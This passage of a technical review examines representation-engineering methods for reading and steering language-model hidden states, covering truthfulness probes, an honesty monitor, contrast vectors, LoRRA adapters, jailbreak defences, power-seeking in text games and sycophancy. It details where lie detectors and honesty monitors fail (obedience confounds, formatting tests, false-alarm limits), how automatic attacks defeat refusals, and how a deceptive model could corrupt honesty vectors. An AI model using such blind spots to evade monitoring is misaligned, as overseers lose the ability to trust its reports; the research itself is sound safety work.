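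On ordinary question-answering tests, LAT was compared with a prompt containing the same number of solved examples. LAT's average accuracy over the three sizes of LLaMA-2 was higher on all five tests, by about 11 points on OpenBookQA and RACE, 6 on the harder part of ARC, and under 2 on the other two. The largest model did worse with LAT on one test, CommonsenseQA, scoring 75.1% compared with 78.5% with the prompt.

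Reading also worked for concepts other than truth. LAT identified the more pleasant of two scenarios 81% of the time, the more probable event 92.6% of the time, and the riskier action 90.7% of the time. In Vicuna-13B, a direction for harmfulness separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy, even when the researchers added a string of nonsense text that made the model comply with most harmful requests. The added text therefore doesn't seem to work by making the model represent a request as harmless.

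These readings depend on the template. When Zou and colleagues gave the model the pleasant and unpleasant scenarios without asking about happiness, accuracy fell sharply. The choice of token can also matter. When they added a sentence to the prompt suggesting a random rating, LAT's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 30% in the 7B model, twice the drop for the heuristic. Reading the hidden states at the word "truthfulness" instead of at the last token limited the fall to 1–6%. The benefit was less consistent in the 70B model, where accuracy fell by 10% at the last token and by 6–19% at the three tokens that make up "truthfulness".

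### Whether the gap shows dishonesty

Zou and colleagues argue from the table that the models often know the truth and knowingly say something else, since LAT finds the true answer much more often than standard scoring does. They define a truthful model as one that avoids false statements and an honest model as one that says what it believes. They even suggest that larger models may be less honest, because the heuristic score rises with size while the standard score doesn't.

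However, LAT differs from standard scoring in two ways. It reads hidden states instead of output, and it asks the model to assess an answer instead of measuring how likely the model is to write it. The heuristic makes only the second change, and in the 70B model it raises accuracy from 29.9% to 59.2%, about three quarters of the way to LAT's best score. That model mostly picks the true answer in its output when asked to judge the answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is concealing what it knows.

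The probability of a sentence is also a poor measure of what a model believes. Zou and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, and each extra token can only lower the total, so the rule favours short answers. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be slightly longer than false ones. This length bias has nothing to do with honesty, though nobody has measured how much of the gap it explains.

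The choice of dataset also affects how much better hidden states are than output for judging whether an answer is true. *TruthfulQA* (2021) built its dataset by writing questions that some people would get wrong, trying them on a model, and dropping those it consistently answered correctly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares readings of hidden states with several measures based on output. On TruthfulQA, the readings reached an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.80–0.94, while the output measures reached only 0.44–0.64. On three ordinary question sets, asking the Qwen2-7B model whether an answer was true worked about as well as reading its hidden states. The paper attributes the gap on TruthfulQA to the model confidently repeating common misconceptions, so that its output reflects a mistaken belief. On this account, the model is wrong but honest, and its hidden states contain traces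 of the right answer that it doesn't use.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) finds a similar gap in arithmetic, where probes can often recover the correct result when the model writes a wrong one. Few people would call a wrong sum a lie. The most plausible explanation is that the hidden states contain partial, noisy information about the result, which a probe can learn to extract better than the model's last step does.

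In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested the dishonesty interpretation more directly, using GPT2-XL, GPT-J and three sets of questions. They trained probes to recognise correct answers and sorted the disagreements between probe and output by how confident each was. If models represented the truth internally but output something else, there should be many cases where the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong. Such cases were rare on two of the three sets. More often, the output was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure, or the probe and the output did better on different questions. On science questions, GPT-J's output was right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6%, and a weighted average of the two 90.5%. Since the average beat the probe alone, the output must have contained information that the probe lacked.

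The third set, CREAK, did have many confident contradictions, but the probe also made many errors there. Training also gives a probe an advantage. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its output became more accurate than the probe on two of the three sets. These models are much weaker than LLaMA-2-Chat, and the study didn't test LAT or TruthfulQA. It therefore can't establish what caused the gap in the table, but it does show that a large gap can arise with little sign of deception.

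A more basic worry is that LAT's direction may not represent truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) warns that a probe may instead track what people commonly believe. LAT's performance on TruthfulQA is good evidence against this, because the benchmark's false answers are common beliefs, and a direction that tracked common belief would score badly.

The dataset has other regularities, though. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could get 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, which is better than LAT's best result. In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question. Namjoo and colleagues could still pick out the true answers in that version 68.9% of the time from six surface features, such as length and the number of negations. The project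 page for *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

LAT had less opportunity to exploit these regularities than a classifier trained on TruthfulQA, because LAT's directions came from other examples. Directions from three different sources also gave similar results. The hidden states therefore probably contain information about truth that standard scoring misses, but the exact percentages are not very reliable. Showing that the model is dishonest would also require showing that it gives the true answer when nothing pushes it towards a false one.

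### The honesty monitor

Zou and colleagues then looked for lies in text a model writes. They used the function template for honesty, with true statements from an existing dataset as the responses. Using the resulting direction, they could identify with over 90% accuracy whether a new example came with the honest or the dishonest instruction.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the statement is true in both versions. The model isn't lying in either, so a direction can separate the versions just by reflecting which instruction precedes the statement. The pairs also don't separate honesty from obedience. A true statement follows the instruction to be honest and breaks the instruction to be dishonest, so a direction for obedience would separate the examples equally well.

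The researchers built the monitor by reversing the sign of the honesty score and adding it up over the 20 middle layers at each token. They tested it on a version of Vicuna-33B without the usual refusals. The total was low when the model said it would admit to copying homework, and high when it said it would tell the police that a killing was self-defence. These two scenarios differ in much more than honesty, so a direction for violence or guilt could have produced the same contrast.

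A better example keeps the scenario fixed. A student with a D- has destroyed the teacher's gradebook and has to report the grade. The model first said it would admit to the D-. When the user added that the student needed to avoid a bad grade, the model said it would claim a B+, and the dishonesty score rose. The monitor also responded to the grade in the first, honest answer. The model gave D a probability of only 39.8% at that token, so with ordinary random sampling it would have claimed a better grade about 60% of the time. The monitor may have detected a real tendency to lie that the most probable text didn't show.

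But the monitor also responds to text that merely discusses lying. In the honest answer, the model wrote that it might be tempting to "say that I did better" but that honesty was important, and the score rose on the quoted words. A similar monitor for immorality responded to "use the gun" in harmless text. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the immorality monitor may not reliably track intent, and they leave a full evaluation of lie detection to later work.

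von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, carried out a much larger test, which included the same honesty direction in Llama 3.3 70B. They had models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters who deny the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the normal assistant answered correctly. Whether a role-played falsehood is a lie is debatable, but a monitor that users rely on for the truth should still flag it.

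The honesty direction, found with PCA, separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.921. But the true answers came with the assistant's prompt and the false ones with a character's, so a detector could score well by recognising the prompt. When both answers followed the character's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.824. The score of a supervised classifier trained on nearly the same honest and dishonest examples fell further, from 0.862 to 0.438.

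Three further tests set truth against something that usually goes with it:

| What the false answer has in its favour | AUROC of the honesty direction |
|---|---|
| It agrees with a character's private belief | 1.000 |
| The model finds it more probable | 0.588 |
| It follows a formatting instruction | 0.069 |

In the last test, the prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, with "(13)" as the true answer in the wrong brackets and "[11]" as the false answer in the right ones. An AUROC of 0.069 means that a false answer in the right format scored as more honest than a true one in the wrong format about 93% of the time. One would expect this if the training pairs had produced a direction that tracked obedience. Nearly all the other existing detectors in the study failed this test too.

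The hidden states contain the necessary information, so the failure comes from the training examples. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, including questions where the instructions called for a wrong answer, which separated obedience from truth. The probe scored at least 0.976 on all five tests. However, they had designed the training data with the last three tests in mind, and they expect other misleading correlations to remain.

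A probe with a high AUROC may not be usable as a monitor, because it can still miss most cases when false alarms have to be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on records of AI agents that use tools under pressure. Its probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns triggered an alarm, it caught 56.8% of the records containing falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Even at the stricter setting, an operator who checks a million neutral turns a day would get about 10,000 false alarms.

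## Controlling a model in representation engineering: fixed vectors, contrast vectors and trained adapters

A direction that predicts a property accurately may have no influence on the output. Zou and colleagues therefore put more trust in reading methods whose directions also work for control, the second part of representation engineering. They call anything that changes the hidden states a controller, and they tried a fixed vector, a vector computed for each input, and a trained addition to the weights.

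### Fixed vectors and vectors for each input

The simplest controller is the reading vector that principal component analysis has already found. Adding it pushes every hidden state in the same direction, whatever the input. In one demonstration, a user asks for a fact about the world and the model correctly names Everest as the highest mountain. When Zou and colleagues subtract the honesty vector, the model answers that the highest mountain is in the United States. When they add the vector, the model answers truthfully even if the prompt tells it to lie. They report that this worked in all cases, but they don't say how many they tried.

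A fixed vector has to represent the difference between truth and falsehood in general. A contrast vector represents the difference that an instruction makes to one particular input. For the TruthfulQA experiments, the instructions were "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". If $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the same input with each instruction, the contrast vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_\ell^{c} = h_\ell(x^+) - h_\ell(x^-)$$

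Activation Addition also subtracts one prompt's hidden states from another's, but neither prompt includes the user's input, so the difference is the same for every user.

Editing several layers causes a complication. A change at layer 10 also alters the hidden states at layer 13, so a vector computed for layer 13 in advance no longer fits. The program therefore works upwards:

1. Compute the contrast vector at the lowest chosen layer.
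2. Multiply it by 0.25 and add it to the hidden states of the plain input, the version without either instruction.
3. With that edit in place, compute the contrast vector for the next chosen layer, add it, and continue in the same way.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, Zou and colleagues edited every third layer from layer 10 upwards. They chose the layers and the coefficient that made truthful answers most probable on a few model-written examples. The contrast vector needs no training, but the model has to process each input once under each of the two instructions and once with neither, which takes more than three times the usual compute.

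Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, reduced this extra computation for a model that reads images as well as text. They wanted the model to refuse requests for help with illegal activity, but to recommend an expert when someone asked for financial or medical advice. No single vector suits both cases, so they computed a separate vector for each training input, using a pair of prompts suited to that input. They then trained a small two-layer network to predict that vector from the hidden state at the end of the user's question. With this network, the model can be steered without the extra runs and without anyone choosing a pair of prompts for each new input. The predicted vectors reduced unsafe answers and hallucinations more than a fixed average vector did.

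### LoRRA: training towards an internal target

Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) trains the effect of the contrast vector into the model. It uses low-rank adapters, which change a weight matrix $W$ by adding the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

In LLaMA-2-13B, each matrix that LoRRA changes is 5,120 by 5,120, or 26.2 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they have only 81,920 numbers. Zou and colleagues attached adapters to the attention query and value weights, which affect where each token gets information from and what information it gets.

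The training data came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses that has nothing to do with TruthfulQA. Each training step works as follows:

1. The original model processes an instruction and its response three times: as they are, with the request for a truthful answer, and with the request for an untruthful one.
2. At each target layer, subtracting the third set of hidden states from the second gives the contrast vector.
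3. Adding a multiple of this vector to the first set gives the target.
4. The model with adapters processes the plain text, and backpropagation adjusts the adapters so that its hidden states move closer to the target.

The loss is the distance between the adapted hidden states and their targets, summed over the target layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\left\|\,m\left(h_\ell^{\text{LoRRA}}(x) - \left[h_\ell(x) + \alpha\, v_\ell^{c} + \beta\, v_\ell^{r}\right]\right)\right\|_2$$

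The mask $m$ is 0 for tokens before the response and 1 for tokens in the response, so only the response counts. The vector $v_\ell^{r}$ is an optional reading vector. Wehner and colleagues describe LoRRA as imitating the addition of a principal component. That description fits the reading vector, but the honesty experiments left it out by setting $\beta = 0$ and used only contrast vectors, with $\alpha = 5$.

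Suppose a hidden state is (1, 2) for the plain text, (1.4, 2.1) with the truthful instruction and (1.0, 2.3) with the untruthful one. The contrast vector is (0.4, −0.2), five times that is (2, −1), and the target is (3, 1). If the adapted model produces (2.5, 1), the loss is 0.5. The target is much further from the plain-text state than either instruction moved it, so LoRRA exaggerates the effect of the instruction. The coefficient of five is 20 times the one for adding contrast vectors directly, probably because the short training run covers only part of the distance to the target.

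LoRRA belongs partly to both families of methods because it uses gradient descent to train an adapter, but the training target is a computed vector. Unlike REMEDI's loss, LoRRA's doesn't measure whether the edited model's output is true. A low loss shows only that the hidden states have moved as intended, and whether this makes the output more truthful depends on the contrast vector.

Training used at most 1,280 examples, in 40 to 80 steps of 16. Zou and colleagues chose the best version of the adapters using ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with known answers, although they call their approach to honesty fully unsupervised. They also restricted the adapters in the 7B model to layers 10 to 18 because training was unstable in later layers. After training, the adapters can be merged into the weights, so the model runs at its normal speed.

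An adapter can make a different change for each input, but it may learn something close to a fixed steering vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined adapters from ordinary fine-tuning by recording what they added to the model's computation at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. On nearly all the tasks, the added vectors lay almost exactly along one line, though their size and sign could vary. LoRRA may behave differently, because those adapters had a different training objective and the analysis covered one layer per task.

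### Adding, amplifying or removing a direction

Zou and colleagues used a vector $v$ to change a hidden state $R$ in three ways. They added or subtracted $v$, applied an operation that depends on the sign of the current reading, $R^\top v$, or used projection to remove the direction of $v$ from $R$. The table applies each operation to two hidden states, with $v$ = (1, 1). The number after each result is its reading.

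| Operation | Formula | Start at (3, 1), reading 4 | Start at (−4, 0), reading −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | $R + v$ | (4, 2), reading 6 | (−3, 1), reading −2 |
| Sign-dependent addition | $R + \text{sign}(R^\top v)\,v$ | (4, 2), reading 6 | (−5, −1), reading −6 |
| Projection | $R - \frac{R^\top v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$ | (1, −1), reading 0 | (−2, 2), reading 0 |

If $v$ represents harmfulness, addition makes later layers treat both the harmful and the harmless input as more harmful. Sign-dependent addition makes them treat the harmful input as more harmful and the harmless one as more harmless, which strengthens the model's existing classification of each. Projection removes the information about harmfulness along $v$ from both.

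Sign-dependent addition only makes sense if a reading of zero separates the two kinds of input. The work on mean-centring found that hidden states share a large offset from zero. Without a correction, the readings could be positive for both harmful and harmless inputs, and the operation would then be the same as addition. Sign-dependent addition also pushes two almost identical inputs in opposite directions if one reading is just above zero and the other is just below.

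Zou and colleagues used addition and projection to compare several ways of finding a direction that represents how pleasant a situation is. To test steering, they cut 250 descriptions of situations in half and had LLaMA-2-Chat-13B complete each one twice, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted. A sentiment classifier then judged whether adding the vector gave the more positive completion. To test removal, they projected out the direction and measured how much harder it became to distinguish pleasant situations from unpleasant ones using the model's hidden states.

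The weights of a trained classifier identified pleasant situations best but hardly changed the completions when used for steering. Subtracting the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love" gave a direction that worked for both reading and steering, but removing it made little difference, so the model must also represent pleasantness in other directions. The difference in means did best overall, and the principal component also did well on all the tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the weights of a trained probe as one possible steering vector, but this experiment, like Li and colleagues' test on truthfulness, suggests they are a poor choice.

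### Truthfulness on TruthfulQA

The main comparison of the controllers uses MC1 with standard scoring, where the model must give the true answer the highest probability. The table shows accuracy in percent. The Activation Addition row is a variant that takes the difference between the last tokens of the two instructions. Zou and colleagues found that this variant worked better than the original method.

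| Control | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | Extra cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.9 | – |
| Activation Addition variant | 33.7 | 38.8 | Negligible |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 | Negligible |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 | More than 3 times the compute |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 | Negligible |

The two fixed vectors add 3 to 7 points, while the contrast vector adds 17 to 18. This gap is good evidence that the best change to a hidden state depends on the input. LoRRA keeps about two thirds of the contrast vector's gain without the extra runs, which makes it the most practical of the three controllers for a model that many people use.

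The result also differs from that of Inference-Time Intervention, which made LLaMA-7B's written answers more truthful but barely changed how it ranked the options. The better ranking in the MC1 experiment doesn't show that the model would also write more truthful answers.

Zou and colleagues say that telling the model to be truthful didn't improve its accuracy, but there are stronger alternatives to editing. The heuristic method from their reading experiments needs no edit, and it did better than LoRRA on the 13B model but much worse on the 7B model. One could also apply the contrast to the output, as PREADD does, and choose the answer whose probability rises most when the instruction changes from untruthful to truthful. This would take two runs per answer. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the 18-point gain requires editing hidden states.

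The gain seems to be real. In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) tested representation engineering as a baseline on three models without chat training. They added difference vectors from contrasting prompts at a single layer, and MC1 accuracy rose from 28.4% to 46.8% on Llama 2-7B, from 29.1% to 43.7% on Llama 2-13B, and from 31.5% to 38.5% on Gemma-7B.

Steering was also tested on two reasoning tasks. The first asked the model to imagine that some fact had changed and then answer a question about a consequence. Llama 2-13B's accuracy rose from 25.4% to 40.6%. The second asked how two members of a family are related, and the same model's accuracy fell slightly, from 64.7% to 64.1%. Steering may help with the first task because the model only has to rely on its prompt instead of what it learned in training, while the second requires an inference that steering towards correct answers in general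 does not supply.

### Refusing harmful requests

A reading vector for harmfulness could help a model refuse harmful requests, but adding it to every input may also make the model refuse harmless ones. Zou and colleagues therefore compared ordinary and sign-dependent addition on Vicuna-13B. They tested 250 harmless and 250 harmful instructions that were not used to find the vector, then repeated the test with two known attacks, one written by hand and one a nonsense string found by automatic search. In the table, the first number is the percentage of harmless instructions the model followed, and the second is the percentage of harmful ones it refused.

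| | No edit | Addition | Sign-dependent addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94 / 99 | 86 / 99 | 88 / 99 |
| Handwritten attack | 98 / 65 | 95 / 78 | 96 / 84 |
| Automatic attack | 98 / 16 | 92 / 81 | 92 / 83 |

Both operations greatly improve resistance to the automatic attack. The sign-dependent version is slightly better throughout, but most of the differences are one or two percentage points, or at most five of the 250 instructions. The clearest difference is in refusals under the handwritten attack, 84% compared with 78%.

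Without an attack, the edit brought no benefit, because the model already refused 99% of harmful instructions. Sign-dependent addition also doubled the share of harmless instructions the model rejected, from 6% to 12%, which the paper plays down by describing the model as still following harmless instructions effectively. This would matter in practice, since most users aren't attacking the model. The attack strings were also general-purpose rather than designed to defeat the edit, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

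Steering vectors can also weaken a model's safeguards, so anyone who can edit its hidden states could make it less safe as well as safer.

Later defences adopted LoRRA's idea of training adapters with a loss on hidden states. The best known, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), changes the hidden states that harmful text produces. According to *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), one part of the loss pushes these states to be at right angles to the original model's, and another keeps the states for ordinary text the same. Training starts with most of the weight on the first part and gradually shifts it to the second. Unlike LoRRA, which trains hidden states towards a specific target, this method only trains the states for harmful text to differ from the original model's.

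Training with a loss on hidden states can change properties that the loss doesn't measure. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* reports that the hidden-state vectors often became much longer after training, although no term in the loss rewarded this. RepBend, a related method that *HARC* (2026) uses as a baseline alongside circuit breakers, combines a loss on hidden states with a penalty for changes to the model's output probabilities. REMEDI's loss similarly includes a term to protect other predictions.

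### Games, quotations and medical cases

Zou and colleagues also used LoRRA to change how models act in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that measure a player's reward and its immoral or power-seeking behaviour. The two contrasting instructions were to play a character who was either "power-seeking and immoral" or "power-aversive and moral". They averaged the scores over 30 games.

| Model and control | Reward | Power | Immorality |
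|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, towards immorality | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7B, none | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7B, away from immorality | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13B, towards immorality | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13B, none | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13B, away from immorality | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Control away from immorality reduced power-seeking by 5–6% and immorality by 4–7%, without meaningful loss of reward. These effects are small, and the results include no measure of how much scores vary between games. Control toward immorality had almost no effect on the 13B model. The comparison also lacks a model that is just told to play a moral character, the obvious alternative because LoRRA's target comes from that same instruction.

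The effect on memorised text was much larger. The researchers made one memorisation vector by contrasting famous quotations with imitations by GPT-4, and a second by doing the same with the openings of famous books. They then gave LLaMA-2-13B the beginnings of more than 100 other well-known quotations. The unedited model completed 89.3% of them word for word. Subtracting the quotation vector lowered this to 47.6%, and subtracting the book-opening vector lowered it to 37.9%.

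As a control, the numbers in each vector were shuffled, which kept its length but changed its direction. The shuffled vectors left the rate at 85.4% and 87.4%, so the large drop depends on the direction. Steering also had little effect on the model's recall of historical dates, with accuracy falling only from 97.2% to 96.2%. However, people wrote the famous texts and GPT-4 wrote the imitations, so the vectors may also encode a difference in style. Moving towards GPT-4's style could disrupt a quotation without acting on memory. The date test can't rule this out, because giving a date depends little on style.

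Zou and colleagues also tried to reduce bias in medical writing. When they asked LLaMA-2-Chat-13B to describe a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 97% of the descriptions mentioned a woman and 60% a Black woman. Subtracting a bias vector reduced these figures to 55% and 13%. The vector came only from examples of racial stereotypes, yet it also affected assumptions about gender, so the researchers conclude that the model has a unified representation of bias. The result fits that explanation, but more varied descriptions aren't necessarily more accurate. As the researchers strengthened the edit, the share of women settled at 50%, which would be right only if half of all sarcoidosis patients were women.

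### Moving the Eiffel Tower

The experiments so far change broad tendencies, while REMEDI and ROME mainly change individual facts. Zou and colleagues also tried changing an individual fact, in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. They used the same false fact as Turner and colleagues, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They had the model write sentences about the tower being in Paris, copied each sentence with "Paris" changed to "Rome", and used the two sets to find a reading vector. They then added the vector while the model answered questions.

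The edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When a question also mentioned the Louvre, the model still placed the museum in Paris and correctly inferred that the two were in different places. This suggests that the edit was specific to the tower and that the model could reason with the new fact.

However, this demonstration covers only a couple of examples. It includes no success rate, no results for other facts, and no comparison with the thousands of CounterFact edits used to test REMEDI. Turner and colleagues' Eiffel Tower vector also looked convincing in its best example but failed in others.

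Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) later tested the general idea on 2,000 CounterFact edits in *SAKE*. They used a modified form of Activation Addition that adds the difference between the hidden states of a prompt for the old fact and one for the new fact. Their method, SAKE, replaces this fixed vector with a linear map, $h' = Ah + b$. It collects hidden states from about 100 paraphrases of each fact, then computes $A$ and $b$ without gradient descent so that the mapped states for the old fact have the same average and spread as those for the new one. A separate rule applies the map only when a prompt is close enough to the paraphrases. The table shows results for Llama 2-7B, in percent.

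| Method | States the new fact | Also does so for paraphrases | Leaves unrelated facts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed difference vector | 90.1 | 33.7 | 81.5 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 68.2 | 93.5 |
| SAKE | 97.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |

The fixed vector usually works for the original wording but usually fails on paraphrases. Averaging over SAKE's paraphrases raised success on paraphrases only slightly, to 40.7%, so most of SAKE's advantage must come from the map. However, when a user cast doubt on the new fact, the model steered with the fixed vector still gave that fact 83% of the time, compared with 1% for the model edited with ROME.

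Inferences like the one about the Louvre are harder. On another benchmark, Scialanga and colleagues asked questions that combine the edited fact with a second one. Llama 2-7B answered 9.6% of one type of these questions correctly with the fixed vector, 27.5% with ROME and 44.3% with SAKE. SAKE's result may be too optimistic, since Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, tested it on this type of question with a smaller set of edits and got only 13%. Their own version, which applies a similar map to the attention outputs of many layers, succeeded on 91% of paraphrases on CounterFact but only 7% of these questions.

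## What each method is for and what data it needs

Steering vectors are rarely used to change a single fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower stands. Wehner and colleagues counted what the papers in their survey tried to control. Of the 121 entries, 64 were broad kinds of behaviour, such as honesty or harmfulness, and only ten were knowledge or beliefs.

The position of an edit usually matches its purpose. REMEDI changes the hidden state at one name, so it mainly affects what the model writes about one person or thing. This suits a task such as making a model treat Anita as an attorney. Contrastive Activation Addition adds its vector at every token of the answer, whatever the answer is about. This suits a task such as making a model less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

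### Making Anita an attorney

In the first task, a text mentions Anita's law office, but the model identifies her as a nurse. The edit should correct this without changing how the model identifies anyone else in the text.

REMEDI needs data on people whose occupations are already known. Hernandez and colleagues trained on 5,000 short biographies from a set of about 397,000, each labelled with an occupation. Training ran for up to 20 passes through the data and stopped early if the loss on 500 held-out examples hadn't improved for two passes. They trained a separate editor for each of GPT-J's 28 layers to find the best layer, which could take up to 560 passes in total.

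That is a lot of work to correct the model about one person. If only Anita needs the correction, it is simpler to search for a single vector that makes "attorney" probable after her name, as ROME does in its first step. This needs one target and no training set. REMEDI makes more sense when thousands of people need the same kind of correction, because each new person requires only a sentence about them. The sentence doesn't have to name the occupation, since the trained function has learned to infer "attorney" from a mention of a law office. The function may not work for other kinds of information, and the researchers trained new ones for facts about famous entities and for features of common nouns.

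Computing a vector for Anita's occupation at her name would require contrasting texts that put the occupation first, such as "The attorney Anita" and "The nurse Anita". "Anita is an attorney" and "Anita is a nurse" would not work because they are identical up to the name, so the hidden states there do not differ. Choosing the right vector requires knowing the occupation, and anyone who knows it can write it in the prompt instead.

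The program would also have to add the vector only at Anita's name. Adding it at every token would shift the whole text towards law and might make other people in it attorneys too.

Hernandez and colleagues tested their probe without the trained function, using the model's own encodings of the descriptions instead. The φ coefficient fell from .26 to .17 for facts from training and from .24 to .08 for facts in the prompt, so the trained function helps, at least for detection. They didn't try a computed vector as an edit. The best evidence on editing is the later CounterFact test, in which a fixed difference vector usually inserted the new fact for the original wording but usually failed on paraphrases.

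### Making a model less sycophantic

REMEDI is poorly suited to sycophancy because every training example needs an entity, an attribute and a target word. Sycophancy isn't a fact about anyone in the text, and no single next word shows whether an answer is sycophantic. Latent steering vectors are no better suited, because each one reproduces a particular sentence.

To change broad behaviour, a learned edit would have to train one vector on many complete answers. Bi-directional Preference Optimization (BiPO), a 2024 method that Wehner and colleagues describe, trains the vector to make preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable. It needs questions that each have a good and a bad answer, and Contrastive Activation Addition needs almost the same data. The two families can therefore require very similar examples and differ mainly in what they compute from those examples.

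Panickssery and colleagues made their sycophancy vector from questions about politics and language-processing research. Subtracting it made sycophantic multiple-choice answers slightly less probable. The 7-billion-parameter model's free-text answers were barely sycophantic before steering, rating 0.58 out of 10. Subtracting the vector lowered the rating to 0.26, while fine-tuning the model against sycophancy left it at 0.58.

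Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested the same kind of vector on newer models, with 300 training questions. With the best layer and strength, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 54% to 78% in Gemma-2-9B and from 62% to 74% in Qwen3.5-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B it rose only from 86% to 88%, a difference of one question out of 50. The researchers only added the vector, so their results don't show how well subtracting it would reduce sycophancy. Wehner and colleagues list three papers that controlled sycophancy and two that failed to reproduce the effect. A computed vector is the more natural choice for this job, but it may not work on a particular model.

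### Requirements side by side

The table uses the settings from the original experiments. "Labels" means judgements about which examples have the property, and "backward passes" means backpropagation through the language model.

| Method | Paired prompts | Labels | Target completions | Examples | Backward passes | Settings to choose | Extra cost in use | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
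| Latent steering vectors | No | No | Yes, the exact sentence | 1 per vector | Up to 500 per sentence | Layer, position | Negligible | Activations and gradients |
| REMEDI | No | Yes, as targets | Yes | 5,000 | Up to 20 rounds of training per layer | Layer, weights of the loss terms | One pass over the description | Activations and gradients |
| Activation Addition | Yes | Only which prompt is positive | No | 1 pair | None | Prompts, layer, coefficient | Negligible | Activations |
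| Inference-Time Intervention | True and false answers | Yes | No | About 40–410 questions | None | Number of heads, strength | Negligible | Activations |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | Yes | Yes | No | 290–1,000 pairs | None | Layer, coefficient | Negligible | Activations |
| Reading vector | Usually | A few, often more | No | Usually 5–128 | None | Template, layers, sign, coefficient | Negligible | Activations |
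| Contrast vector | Two opposite instructions | A few, for settings | No | None to compute it | None | Instructions, layers, coefficient | More than 3 times the compute | Activations |
| LoRRA | Two opposite instructions | A few, for settings | No | Up to 1,280 | 40–80 training steps | Instructions, layers, strength, rank | None after merging | Weights and gradients |

The contrast vector needs additional inference steps, although Wehner and colleagues write that no representation engineering method does and list efficiency as an advantage of the approach.

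When a pair consists of instructions to behave well and to behave badly, the method relies on the model obeying them. Wehner and colleagues give the example of a deceptive model that is told to be honest. Its hidden states might represent "the human wants me to be honest" instead of an intention to be honest, and the vector computed from them would then have the same error.

### What "unsupervised" leaves out

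Zou and colleagues describe their usual procedure as unsupervised. For truthfulness, they fitted the direction without labels but used labels to choose its sign and layer. When the direction came from exam questions, they made this choice using 25 more labelled questions. When it came from examples written by the model, they used five more such examples, and when it came from TruthfulQA's six sample questions, they reused those six.

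So few labels are enough because they are used only to choose a layer and a sign. LLaMA-2-13B has 40 layers, and the direction at each layer can have either sign, which gives 80 candidates. Training a supervised probe at a single layer requires using labels to fit 5,120 numbers.

In other experiments, labels were already necessary for preparing the data:

- For honesty, the researchers used only true statements, so someone had to sort these from the false ones.
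- For harmfulness, they took 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions and put one of each in every pair, to strengthen the signal.
- For power, they used scenarios that people had ranked by how much power they involved. Pairing scenarios with very different ranks gave directions that generalised better.

The honesty method also uses two opposite instructions, which determine which hidden states count as positive for every text. This saves a great deal of labelling, but the person who writes the instructions still has to define the difference between positive and negative.

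Zou and colleagues reasonably argue for using unlabelled data because human labels contain mistakes. They consider this especially important for finding concepts in models that surpass people. However, someone still has to check the direction's sign and the layer on cases that people can judge, so "lightly supervised" would describe most of these experiments better. Nothing guarantees that the direction remains correct on harder cases.

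Contrastive Activation Addition needs labelled data but no optimisation. Panickssery and colleagues used labelled answers to compute the vector, choose the layer and measure the result. Latent steering vectors need no labels, because any sentence can serve as its own target, but they do take hundreds of steps of gradient descent.

### What "optimisation-free" means

Wehner and colleagues use "optimisation-free" to describe only how a method finds its direction. Contrastive Activation Addition therefore counts as optimisation-free, and so does LoRRA, even though LoRRA then trains adapters by gradient descent. Their survey has a separate category for whether a method trains weights. Inference-Time Intervention doesn't count as optimisation-free because it trains probes to choose attention heads, although the vector it adds is a difference in means, as in Contrastive Activation Addition.

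Strictly speaking, even a difference in means solves an optimisation problem. It is the single vector that brings the negative examples as close as possible to their positive partners:

$$v = \arg\min_u \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left\|h_k^{-} + u - h_k^{+}\right\|^2$$

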